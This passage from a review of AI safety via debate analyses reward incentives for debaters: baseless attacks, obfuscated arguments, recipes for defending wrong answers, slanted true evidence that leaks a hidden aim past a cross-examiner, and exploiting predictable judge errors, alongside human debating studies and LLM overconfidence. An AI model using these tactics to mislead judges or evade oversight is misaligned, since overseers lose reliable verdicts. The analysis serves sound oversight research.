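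The judge must be able to recognise a refutation, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it can. The researchers prompted copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with either true or false background beliefs, then had them judge debates and discuss their verdicts in panels of three. Judges who alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for judges who alone held the wrong answer. The paper suggests that this could challenge the claim about lying. The evidence is indirect, because the judges were defending beliefs given to them in a prompt and had not been trained to expose lies.

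All these conditions concern the honesty of answers and don't determine how a debater should behave when its opponent is right. Suppose Alice correctly says 25 and splits the range honestly. With a perfect judge, Bob loses whether he concedes at once or disputes every split, so conceding makes no difference to his reward. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, Bob has a chance of winning only if he disputes.

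### The price of conceding

The critic's reward is one minus the chance that the judge accepts the proposer's answer, even when the critic knows the answer is correct. Google DeepMind used a similar rule in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models trained on the verdicts of a model judge. Under the judge's instructions, Alice wins if her original answer is correct and Bob wins if it is incorrect.

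In this invented example, the judge accepts the correct answer 95% of the time if the critic confirms it and 80% of the time if the critic makes a baseless attack. The critic's expected reward is therefore 0.05 for confirming and 0.20 for attacking. Suppose we then add a penalty for baseless attacks and detect half of them.

| Critic's move | Judge accepts | Reward with no penalty | With a penalty of 0.30 | With a penalty of 0.40 |
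|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the answer | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Attack it baselessly | 80% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The penalty must exceed 0.30 before confirming gives the critic a higher expected reward than attacking. In general, it must exceed the gain from attacking (here 0.15) divided by the chance of being caught. If only one baseless attack in ten is caught, the penalty must exceed 1.50, which is more than the whole reward for winning a debate. Baseless attacks are also hardest to catch where designers most want to use debate, because whoever can reliably tell that an attack is baseless can usually tell that the answer was right. Designers can avoid this problem in training by using questions with known answers, but the critic's habits may not carry over to other questions.

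A real critic will often be unsure whether the answer is right. With the penalty still at 0.40, attacking a correct answer earns 0.05 less than confirming it. If attacking a wrong answer earns 0.50 more than confirming it, the critic can expect to gain by attacking whenever it thinks the answer has more than a one in eleven chance of being wrong. The judge benefits from hearing about a doubt that small, but a virtuous critic would present it as a small doubt. A critic rewarded for rejections gets more reward by presenting it as a serious objection, unless the judge can tell the difference.

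*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a general measure of this kind, the agent score difference, which captures how far a protocol favours truth-telling over deception. A similar comparison for conceding gives a difference of −0.15 with the invented figures and no penalty. The difference becomes more negative the more often the judge falls for baseless attacks. A negative difference implies that critics should concede less as training goes on, a prediction researchers can check.

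The critic's difficulty comes partly from its role. In the 2018 game, both debaters may open with the same answer and compete to say the most useful things about it, so they can agree at the start without either losing. A critic that can win only if the answer is rejected doesn't have this option. Irving and colleagues advise against rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because designers have no independent test of honesty and the debaters could collude by telling lies that agree with each other. If designers penalize the critic and keep the game zero-sum by giving the proposer the points the critic loses, the proposer can gain by making its correct answers look suspicious.

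Win-or-lose scoring also encourages a debater that is behind to gamble, because conceding gracefully earns the same reward as being caught making things up. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who starts a large fight when losing, since the size of a defeat doesn't matter. Suppose the judge could score each debater from −1 to 1, and a debater is heading for −0.4. A misleading argument would give it a 30% chance of scoring 0.2 and a 70% chance of scoring −1. This lowers its average score to −0.64 but raises its chance of winning from zero to 30%. Graded scores would discourage the gamble, but the judge would have to provide more information.

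### Granting a point to win the rest

Admitting one weak point may help a debater win. A proposer that admits a counterexample to its divisibility rule looks fair-minded, and the judge may then trust its remaining points.

Granting a point is a sign of honesty only if honest debaters do it more often than dishonest ones. In another invented example, honest debaters make a small concession in 60% of debates and dishonest ones in 20%. A judge who started out undecided should be 75% confident that a debater who concedes is honest. If training rewards small concessions, dishonest debaters will learn to make them too. Once they do so in 50% of debates, the judge's confidence should fall to about 55%. A judge who doesn't notice the change will still trust debaters who concede as much as before. Concessions are harder to copy when the false answer depends on the point being conceded, because a dishonest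 debater can't grant that point without giving up its case.

Some judging rules make even small concessions risky. The judging criteria in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) count any unanswered argument as conceded and any shift in a debater's position against its credibility, so a debater has reason to contest everything. The 2018 rule that one exposed flaw is enough to win has a similar effect, because granting a point may expose that flaw.

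Admitting uncertainty about a claim is another way of conceding something. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of the 2018 protocol with human debaters and judges, and found that rewarding wins could encourage overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The claim will turn out to be true 98% of the time, and in those cases the judge will prefer the dishonest debater's figure.

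Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to score debaters by how strongly the outcome supports one debater's probability over the other's. With natural logarithms, the honest debater loses about 0.02 points each time the claim is true and gains about 5.3 each time it is false, for an average gain of roughly 0.09. This rewards calibrated doubt, but only if someone eventually finds out whether the claim was true.

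### The last word

Suppose that halfway through the divisibility debate, the critic drops the word "consecutive" from the proposer's claim. The proposer can quote the original wording, and the judge may then trust the critic less. Irving and colleagues want judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even when the exposure doesn't settle the original question. A reward for winning encourages fair representation to the extent that debaters risk this punishment. For that risk to exist, the opponent must notice the distortion and still have a turn to correct it.

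Exposing a flaw also helps only if the judge recognises it as one, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) closely examines twelve debates on logic problems in which the strongest judge reached the wrong verdict. In eleven of them, the judge's own logical error was the cause, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. A reward for winning would have given those debaters nothing for their accurate objections, though twelve failures can't show how common this is.

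If the critic saves a distortion, such as a misquotation, for the final turn, the proposer cannot correct it and the judge has to find the mistake. The proposer might see this coming and warn the judge, but it would have to guess which distortion to expect and use space it needs for its argument.

The digit experiment shows how much the order of turns can matter. When the liar did not have to name a digit and the debaters revealed six pixels in all, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when it moved last and 67.4% when it moved first. When the liar had to commit to a digit, the gap was smaller, with win rates of 90.4% and 87.4%. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player can copy any winning strategy of the first by ignoring the previous move. Debaters who only reveal pixels can't misquote each other, so these figures measure only the general advantage of moving last.

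They suggest holding each debate twice with the order reversed, or having both debaters speak at the same time. Reversing the order shares the advantage between the debaters, but whoever speaks last can still make misleading claims that go unanswered. If they speak at the same time, neither can answer the other's closing statement. If a debate runs until one side resigns, the schedule doesn't guarantee either side an unanswered turn. A fixed limit brings the problem back and also makes stalling useful. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) finds incentives to stall and to confuse the judge even in a very simple mathematical model of debate.

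### Fixed sides and separate debates

A debater with an assigned side still has good reason to listen. It can't rebut an argument it has misunderstood, and to predict the next attack, it may need to work out privately that its own answer is wrong. So the reward can support open-mindedness in Kwong's narrower sense, or at least the attention to opposing views that such open-mindedness requires. But the debater gets no reward for acting on what it learns, because it wins only if the verdict favors its assigned answer.

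Letting debaters choose their own answers restores part of the incentive, because a debater that examines both sides before it speaks can pick the one it will find easier to defend. If the judge is reliable, that will usually be the true one. After the opening statement, the rule against switching commits the debater to its answer. Irving and colleagues consider using a different agent for each turn and rewarding each one separately, so that a later agent would have no reason to defend an earlier agent's mistake. But the judge would then have to rate individual statements mid-debate, and an amateur who can see who won a game of Go may not know which moves were mistakes.

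Scoring each debate separately removes the incentive to build a reputation for fairness, and letting debaters remember earlier debates doesn't restore it. Irving and colleagues note that in a repeated zero-sum game, a debater does at least as well by treating each debate separately. People who argue often can both benefit from being courteous to each other, but when two debaters' payoffs always sum to one, one can gain only at the other's expense. A judge who remembers past conduct could restore the incentive, but not easily in self-play, where the same model argues both sides. A judge who learns that the model misquotes its opponents will trust both sides less.

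### Arguments too long to check

In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, debaters used several dishonest tactics that the original rules didn't punish. They evaded questions, deliberately misinterpreted their opponents, and combined true claims into a misleading whole. Some made an ambiguous statement early and later chose whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers gradually repaired the protocol by making debaters state explicit claims and objections, and by letting them argue about whether a set of true claims supported the conclusion.

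The debate protocol uses cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. It saves a copy of the debater when the debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is being disputed, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If its answers conflict with what the debater says later, the opponent can show the judge the inconsistency. This penalizes a dishonest debater for vagueness without requiring a general judgment about its character.

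One tactic that survived was the obfuscated argument, in which a debater reaches a false conclusion through so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one. Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a large number that mathematicians know to be composite although they have not found its factors. (They doubt that this case would cause trouble in practice.) The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it either. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest side's proof must contain an error somewhere.

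Barnes and Christiano also describe a general recipe for defending a wrong answer. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After many rounds it has probably collected enough false but plausible assumptions to support its answer. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The honest arguments were also long. They had around 30 steps, in argument trees that the researchers had less than half expanded. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only about 74% sure that all of them are correct.

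The honest reply to an obfuscated argument is "I think there is a mistake here, but I can't find it". A virtue theorist would approve, but the judge has no good reason to reward this reply, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound proof and look just as modest.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) responded by changing the second debater's task. As Buhl and colleagues describe the protocol, a prover breaks its argument into sub-claims and an estimator assigns each a probability. The estimator can therefore express doubt about a long argument without locating the flaw. If small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much, an honest debater can win with roughly the same computing power as a dishonest opponent. Where this stability assumption fails, the protocol gives no answer, which is safer than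 a wrong answer but not much use if it happens often. The assumption looks least secure for long chains of argument in which every step has to hold.

### True statements chosen to steer the judge

A debater can also influence a judge without saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe is right and could win with any of several sets of true evidence. The debater chooses the set that also suggests maintenance was neglected, an issue nobody asked the judge to consider.

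A debater trained to win can be modelled as maximising Φ + λΨ, where Φ is success in the debate, Ψ is a hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that aim. If many winning strategies are available, the debater can choose among them to serve Ψ. In one example, the hidden aim is to reveal information about a second hypothesis. The debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and a cross-examiner can challenge any report. The debater shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on the second hypothesis. If the shift is smaller than 1/(16d), where d is at least 150 and grows with the computation's sensitivity to errors, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation would answer yes.

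The information that leaks is at least proportional to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, up to a ceiling. When d is 150, the largest shift the theorem covers is 1/2400, so the product reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds, each covering a single bit of the computation. The theorem therefore proves that a leak is possible, but is weaker evidence of a practical danger, although larger shifts might also go unnoticed. The measure also counts any information about the hidden hypothesis, whether or not it misleads the judge.

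Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner challenge the average error over the last W rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds, but a steady slant doesn't. This catches shifts of at least 1/(d√W), so W must exceed 256 for the check to be guaranteed to catch any of the small shifts the first theorem covers. With this check, a debater whose slant is large enough to catch wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unslanted one wins at least 3 times in 5. A wider window catches smaller slants but gives the judge more to check.

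In this model, the reward for winning neither encourages nor discourages slanted selection of evidence, so the debater must have acquired its hidden aim somewhere else. Even without a hidden aim, selective evidence can earn more reward when it exploits a mistake that the judge tends to make.

### Errors a debater can count on

Predictable errors by a judge are more dangerous than random ones because a dishonest debater can exploit them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine such errors in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they warn that majority voting preserves any bias that the judges share. If three judges each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 10% of the time. In the same paper's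 tests with copies of one model, panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a judge has to be reliable on every claim to which a dishonest debater could steer the debate, so average accuracy is the wrong standard. Suppose a debate could end on any of 50 claims, and the judge has a 2% chance of being wrong about each, independently of the others. The judge then has a 64% chance of being wrong about at least one. A debater that can find such a claim and steer the debate to it will win far more often than the 2% figure suggests. Experiments in which debaters defend fixed statements can't measure this danger, because the debaters can't search for claims the judge gets wrong.

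## Evidence from human debaters and their audiences

Whether a critic gains by conceding depends on how the judge reacts, and the acceptance rates used above to illustrate this were invented. Psychologists have measured how real people react to speakers who concede, acknowledge the other side or refuse to change their position, and economists have measured how arguing an assigned side affects the arguer's own beliefs.

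### What an assigned side does to belief

People usually argue for what they already believe, so it is hard to tell whether arguing for a view strengthens belief in it. Competitive debating avoids this problem because the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, ran field experiments at four international competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions. The debaters had more than two years of debating experience on average. At these competitions, two teams of two argue for a motion and two teams argue against it. Debaters learn the motion and their side 15 minutes before they speak, and they may not research the topic.

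The debaters filled in surveys at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and after each hour-long debate but before hearing the result. They estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, for example, they estimated the chance that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. A high figure would have helped the side supporting the motion. Debaters also estimated how likely that side was to win most of the parallel debates on the same motion, excluding the one in their own room, so the answer reflected confidence in the case rather than in their own ability. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

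Accurate answers to the probability questions improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. A debater who gave a statement a 70% chance of being true had a 91% chance of winning if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Under this rule, debaters had the best chance of winning when they reported their real estimates.

At the start of the tournament, the two groups' factual beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group leaned towards its own side. The table gives the gap between the groups, with standard errors in brackets. The confidence figures come from the online tournaments, the only ones that repeated the confidence question after the debate.

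| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points (1.1) | 5.1 points (1.3) |
| Confidence in the side's case | 6.9 points (1.3) | 7.9 points (1.3) |
| Charity donation, in steps on a nine-step scale | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.20 (0.10) |

Across all four tournaments, the gaps in factual belief and confidence before the debate were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the size found in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that laboratory researchers chose topics where the effect could be large, and that journals favoured large results. The online adjudicators, who knew the motions but had no side to argue, gave answers between those of the two sides. They were also slightly more accurate, with a 69% chance of winning the prize against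 about 65% for debaters.

The debate did not clearly undo the shift. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed by about two points, but the uncertainty was almost as large as the change. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller change. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap was still 80% as large as it had been right after the debates.

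The debaters had been listening, though, since the number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 during the debate. This is some evidence of open-mindedness in Kwong's narrow sense, but the debaters mostly did not let the new arguments change their estimates.

### Why debaters persuade themselves

During preparation, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. These percentages are less certain than the gaps, because nobody randomly assigned how many arguments a debater thought of. The explanation is still plausible, because a debater who spends 15 minutes looking for reasons on one side, and then forgets how one-sided the search was, will overestimate that side's strength.

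On this account, which fits Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning, self-persuasion is a by-product of preparing to argue. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers propose instead that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since someone who believes a claim won't give themselves away with nervous tics. The tournament data can't distinguish between the two theories, but they offer weak evidence that belief helps. Debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament happened to match the side they later drew scored slightly higher, though the difference was only marginally significant. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes clearer evidence from an earlier laboratory experiment, in which people became more confident about their test performance when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well.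 Raising people's confidence directly also made them more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they said it.

Larger rewards for accuracy didn't reliably reduce the bias. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize had no visible effect on factual beliefs, and its apparent effect on confidence could have been chance. Awareness of the bias doesn't seem to remove it either. Adjudicators, most of whom had debating experience, predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, compared with an actual gap of 7.8, and their prediction for confidence was almost exactly right.

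### Does practice make debaters more open-minded?

Because everyone in the experiment was already a debater, randomly assigning sides shows how taking a side affects debaters, but not whether years of debating make a person more or less open-minded. Comparing members of debating societies with other students wouldn't settle this either, since students who like hearing both sides may be more likely to join.

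In the most encouraging result from the tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among debaters with less than the median experience and about 4 among the more experienced. Practice may have taught the experienced debaters to keep their beliefs separate from their speeches. But selection may be a problem here too, because people who are good at this may enjoy debating more and stay longer. The more experienced debaters were, however, just as overconfident in their assigned side.

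There is better evidence that debating can weaken the beliefs people bring to it. Before the debates, debaters whose politics aligned with the motion held factual beliefs 4.6 points more favourable to it than other debaters did. Afterwards, the difference was 1.4 points. Many debaters had just spent an hour arguing against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that political differences shrank because the debate constantly reinforced debaters' assigned sides but not their politics. The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because each estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points and no comparison group sat out the debate.

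Research on people who aren't competing suggests that the goal of an argument matters. Schwardmann and colleagues cite work by Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) and by Perkins (2019) in which explicit prompts to consider the opposing side led to more balanced arguments. They also cite Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015), who studied dialogue aimed at consensus as a way to reduce my-side bias, the tendency to favour reasons for one's own view. A teacher who has students argue both sides of a question and then discuss what they really think changes their goal as well as giving them practice, so if the students become more open-minded, competition may not be the cause.

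### Answering the other side

Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions the case against its own conclusion. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis compared two-sided and one-sided messages across 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raised an objection without refuting it were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible. Another meta-analysis found the same effects on persuasiveness. In advertising, refuting objections made no significant difference, though few studies tested this.

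These effects are probably small. A review of 1,149 studies covering 30 choices about message design, including this one, found statistically significant differences that were too small to matter much in practice. The direction still matters for a reward that compares two speakers thousands of times. A proposer who brings up the number 12 and explains why the repaired divisibility rule survives it should persuade people slightly more often than one who ignores it. A proposer who admits that 12 is a problem and has no answer should do slightly worse than one who ignores it, though the one who admits it may be more honest. But ignoring the objection is riskier in a debate than in these studies, because an opponent can raise it.

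In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) analysed 108 public debates in the United States between 2006 and 2015. Teams of two or three experts argued for or against a motion. The audience voted before and after each debate, and the team that gained more votes won. The researchers looked for words that one side introduced during the open discussion and the other side used at least twice. Only about 3% of new words, or roughly ten per debate, met this test. Winners picked up more of their opponents' words than losers did.

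This seems to show a reward for engaging with the other side, even though most of the engagement was hostile. Three annotators examined 50 of these words in context and found that opponents took up a point to challenge it in 26 cases and to support it in seven. The purpose was unclear in four cases, and in the other 13 the two sides were using the word for different ideas. In a debate about millennials, for example, one side called them "digital natives" and the other replied that members of an older generation had founded the companies that made them so.

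Measures of this kind predicted the winner 63% of the time, or 65% with the most useful ones selected, compared with 50% for guessing. The study can't rule out that the winning teams were better debaters who also happened to listen more closely.

Human audiences therefore seem to reward debaters for answering their opponents, but neither line of research shows that they reward fair representation. A message that refutes a distorted objection still counts as refutational, and a debater who twists an opponent's point will usually reuse the opponent's words. The critic who drops "consecutive" from the proposer's claim and attacks what is left would count as engaging with the proposer under Zhang and colleagues' measure.

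### Sounding receptive

In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) studied language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They trained an algorithm to recognise words and phrases that readers find receptive. In discussions of contentious policies, government executives rated as receptive by their partners and the algorithm were considered better teammates and advisers. The executives' own ratings of their receptiveness did not predict this. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In an experiment, people who followed a "receptiveness recipe" based on the algorithm wrote messages that others found more persuasive.

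People can judge a message to be persuasive without being persuaded by it, but receptiveness doesn't appear to reduce a speaker's influence much. In an experiment on disagreements about COVID-19 vaccines, people trained in receptive language were as persuasive as people told only to be as persuasive as possible. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) describes a study in which ordinary people tried to change the minds of others who disagreed with them. About 30% of the attempts succeeded, and the best persuaders took the other person's perspective and emphasised common ground.

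A later paper, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, gives an updated version of the algorithm and its weights. Phrases of agreement and acknowledgement, such as "I understand" and "you are right", each add about 0.26 to the score, while hedges and expressions of personal opinion add only about 0.04 to 0.05. Negations such as "did not" subtract 0.07, and words that introduce reasons, such as "because" and "therefore", lower the score very slightly.

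A debater could easily score well on this measure without being open-minded. "I understand your point, and I think you may be saying that the product of any three whole numbers is divisible by 6" would count as receptive even though it is a straw man. The critic's accurate objection, that 12 is *not* divisible by 24, contains a negation, which lowers its score. The algorithm works well for its intended purpose of identifying which words make people feel heard. Used as a reward in AI debate, it would reinforce those words whether or not the debater had understood anything.

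The later paper also shows that people can learn the wording quickly. The researchers asked 729 people to reply to a political opponent, and gave about half of them instructions in receptive language and a chance to win $50 for writing one of the 20 most receptive messages. Their messages scored 1.44 standard deviations higher than the control group's. According to slides from the Harvard Kennedy School, people who are only told to sound receptive tend to become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said. The skill therefore takes some teaching, but participants didn't have to change their political views to learn it.

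Some of the effects went deeper than appearance. Among 2,328 other people who replied to these messages, those who had received a receptive one wrote more receptively themselves, by 0.31 standard deviations. This increase was about a seventh of the original writers' increase. Less than half of it came from repliers using the same features as the writer, such as answering a hedge with a hedge. Another 38% came from repliers using different receptive features, which the researchers take as a sign of real engagement. They also found, and then replicated, an improvement in how people rated their opponents. Human audiences therefore reliably reward the appearance of open-mindedness, and they may also reward the disposition, but only as far as it shows in what someone says.

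### Backing down

Conceding is harder to fake than receptive wording, because the speaker has to give something up. John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one’s stance in spite of the evidence*, first studied a competition in which 84 entrepreneurs pitched their businesses to investors. The investors asked questions and sometimes contradicted what an entrepreneur had said. Only 20 entrepreneurs backed down on anything. Their odds of reaching the final were 5.87 times as high as the others' odds, but the difference in likelihood was smaller than that figure suggests. It implies that 11 of the 20 who backed down advanced, compared with 11 of the 64 who didn't, so those who backed down were about three times as likely to advance.

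Better entrepreneurs may have been more willing to back down, and some of those who held firm may never have faced a good objection. John and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 311 people read about an entrepreneur who had left labour costs out of a profit forecast. An experienced moderator pointed out the mistake, and the entrepreneur either corrected the forecast or insisted that it was right. Readers rated whether the entrepreneur should advance on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 4.95 to the one who corrected the forecast and 3.45 to the one who didn't. They rated the entrepreneur who backed down as more intelligent (5.13 against 3.97) but less confident (4.50 against 5.65).

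Which impression matters more depends on what the audience is looking for. In one comparison, 186 people read how two candidates had behaved in a debate and then chose between them. For an engineering job, 73% preferred the candidate who had changed position, but only 49% did for a job as a motivational speaker.

The subject of the disagreement matters too. In another experiment, people read about someone who had taken a position on whether capital punishment deters crime. In one version, the person was asked about the available evidence and then saw a study that contradicted their answer. Readers thought those who backed down had better judgment than those who didn't (4.72 versus 3.81 on average). In the other version, the person was asked for a personal opinion and learned only that someone else disagreed. Readers thought those who backed down in this version had worse judgment (3.74 versus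 4.60). Cialdini, Braver and Lewis (1974) similarly found that observers saw people who resisted persuasion on matters of taste as more intelligent.

John and colleagues interpret the reversal as a difference between facts and opinions, but the two versions also differed in the reasons for conceding. A study is a reason to change one's mind about deterrence, while one stranger's contrary vote is a very poor reason to concede. Readers may have been distinguishing justified concessions from unjustified ones, like those of Cohen's Concessionaire. On either interpretation, audiences reward a concession when they can see that it is justified and punish it when they can't. Backing down made people look less confident in both versions.

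Francesca Gino co-authored both this study and the 2020 receptiveness paper. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that, during a dispute over the integrity of data in some of Gino's other work, six researchers contacted 143 co-authors about 138 joint papers and asked whether Gino had helped collect the data. Their website, Many Co-Authors, publishes the answers without vetting them. It covers all of Gino's joint papers, so a paper's inclusion isn't evidence of a problem. The main receptiveness findings are also supported by the later experiments, which used new participants. The experiments on backing down would be more convincing with similar support.

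### From people to models

John and colleagues also asked why people so rarely back down if audiences often respect it. Participants correctly predicted how others would see them, so ignorance wasn't the reason. In an experiment with 816 people, 56% changed a position that the evidence contradicted when they expected one person to see their decision, compared with 51% when they expected twenty. Paying them to appear intelligent instead of confident made no difference. The researchers conclude that people want to avoid embarrassment. A model has no obvious pride to protect, although it may have learned from its training data the habits of people who do. If a model trained to debate refuses to concede, its training reward is a more likely explanation than fear of embarrassment.

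Whether AI debaters persuade themselves as people do depends partly on why people do it. If people deceive themselves to hide nervous tics, self-deception would bring little benefit to a model that communicates in text. If self-persuasion comes from a one-sided search for reasons, it could affect a model too, because the paragraphs the model has just written for one answer are in its context when it estimates its chances of winning. Researchers have found that models' confidence often grows during debates, which is at least consistent with the second explanation.

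The tournament debaters also had convictions from outside the contest, and debating against their own politics seems to have softened those convictions. A model may have no comparable commitment on the question it is given. Human debaters also have friends and work outside debate, where arguing to win would be a nuisance, and they can stop if they dislike what debating does to them. The tournament study measured how one assignment affected a person's beliefs over a day or two, whereas reinforcement learning changes the debater itself after each batch of verdicts. The model can learn different habits only from whatever else its developers train it to do.

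The findings about audiences should apply more directly when the judge is a person. However, readers in the forecast experiment knew that the moderator was right about the labour costs, while judges in AI debate often can't tell whether an objection is sound. To such a judge, a debater who gives way to a good objection may look much like one who gives way to a stranger's opinion. The entrepreneur could also correct the forecast and still win, whereas a critic who concedes that the proposer's answer is right has conceded the debate.

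## How untrained models behave when told to win

To find out how rewarding a model for winning changes the way it argues, researchers need to know how it argued beforehand. "Untrained" here means only that the model has not been trained to debate. Developers have already trained it as an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people liked, which may have made it agreeable or overconfident.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

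In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten models that were available in early 2025 debated six policy motions, including one on letting voters recall US state governors. Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. Both sides wrote each speech at the same time, after reading all the earlier ones. After each speech, a debater bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in private notes. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups, collecting bets from 120 debaters per set-up.

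| Set-up | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told that their odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies whose bets are public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. A strong model may be right to give itself an 80% chance against a weak one, but the weak one should then give itself 20%. The average estimate across all debaters should therefore be 50% at every stage, whoever is judging. By the end of the debates between different models, the two sides' estimates added up to about 167% on average, and in all 60 debates both sides put their own chances above 50%.

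The steady rise in confidence is also a mistake. A well-calibrated debater becomes more confident after some speeches and less confident after others, and these changes should average out to zero. If a debater can predict that its confidence will go up, it should raise it now. This reasoning doesn't depend on who won, which matters because the study's six AI judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates.

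Telling the copies that their odds were exactly even lowered the average opening bet by 14 points. The later rise to 57.1% is less clear evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because about half of it came from two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, that had opened well below 50%. Two others, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, finished where they had started, at about 50%. When QwQ-32B debated its own copy without being told the odds were even, its confidence rose by 17.6 points. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also told the debaters with public bets that their odds were even. If they did, it hardly affected those bets.

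### What the bets say about open-mindedness

A debater can expect to win without believing its side of the motion, just as a lawyer can expect an acquittal while believing that the client is guilty. It can also take the other side's case seriously and still expect the judge to reject it. But a debater with an assigned side can't change its answer, so its private bet on winning is one of the few places where a good objection could have a visible effect. If debaters had given their opponents' speeches proper weight, the average bet should not have risen.

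The private notes suggest that at least some debaters understood the objections. One debater, defending recall elections against a copy of itself, wrote that the other side's arguments about instability were persuasive and that it might not have answered a concern about well-funded campaigns. It called the debate "very close" but decided to bet more than 50 to show its confidence. This debater was open-minded in Kwong's sense, but the opposing arguments didn't bring its bet down to even odds.

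The design of the debates may have contributed to the rise. When a debater placed its last bet, it had seen all three of its own speeches but only two of its opponent's. A debater that failed to allow for the missing speech would count its latest points as unanswered. The rebuttal template also required a section headed "Why We Prevail", so debaters wrote out reasons they would win shortly before estimating their chances. Human debaters may persuade themselves through a similar one-sided search for reasons.

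Much of the debaters' overconfidence seems to come from what they have just been thinking about, since changing the prompt reduces the rise in their confidence. In ordinary debates between copies of the same model, confidence rose by 11.1 points over the debate. It rose by only 3.1 points when the researchers asked debaters to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they themselves might, and by 6.7 points when debaters were told that their opponent, actually another copy, was highly skilled. A fixed refusal to listen would be harder to change by adding a sentence to the prompt.

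The bets are also an imperfect measure of what a debater believed. The researchers describe a game in which the winner collected both stakes. Those rules don't reward an accurate estimate, whereas the prize in the economists' study of human debaters did. One debater reasoned that it should bet the maximum because its copy would bet high. But bluffing probably explains little of the main result. Another model compared the bets with the private notes, and in debates between different models it judged that 94.4% matched and 3.1% were too high.

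### Arguing against a prior belief

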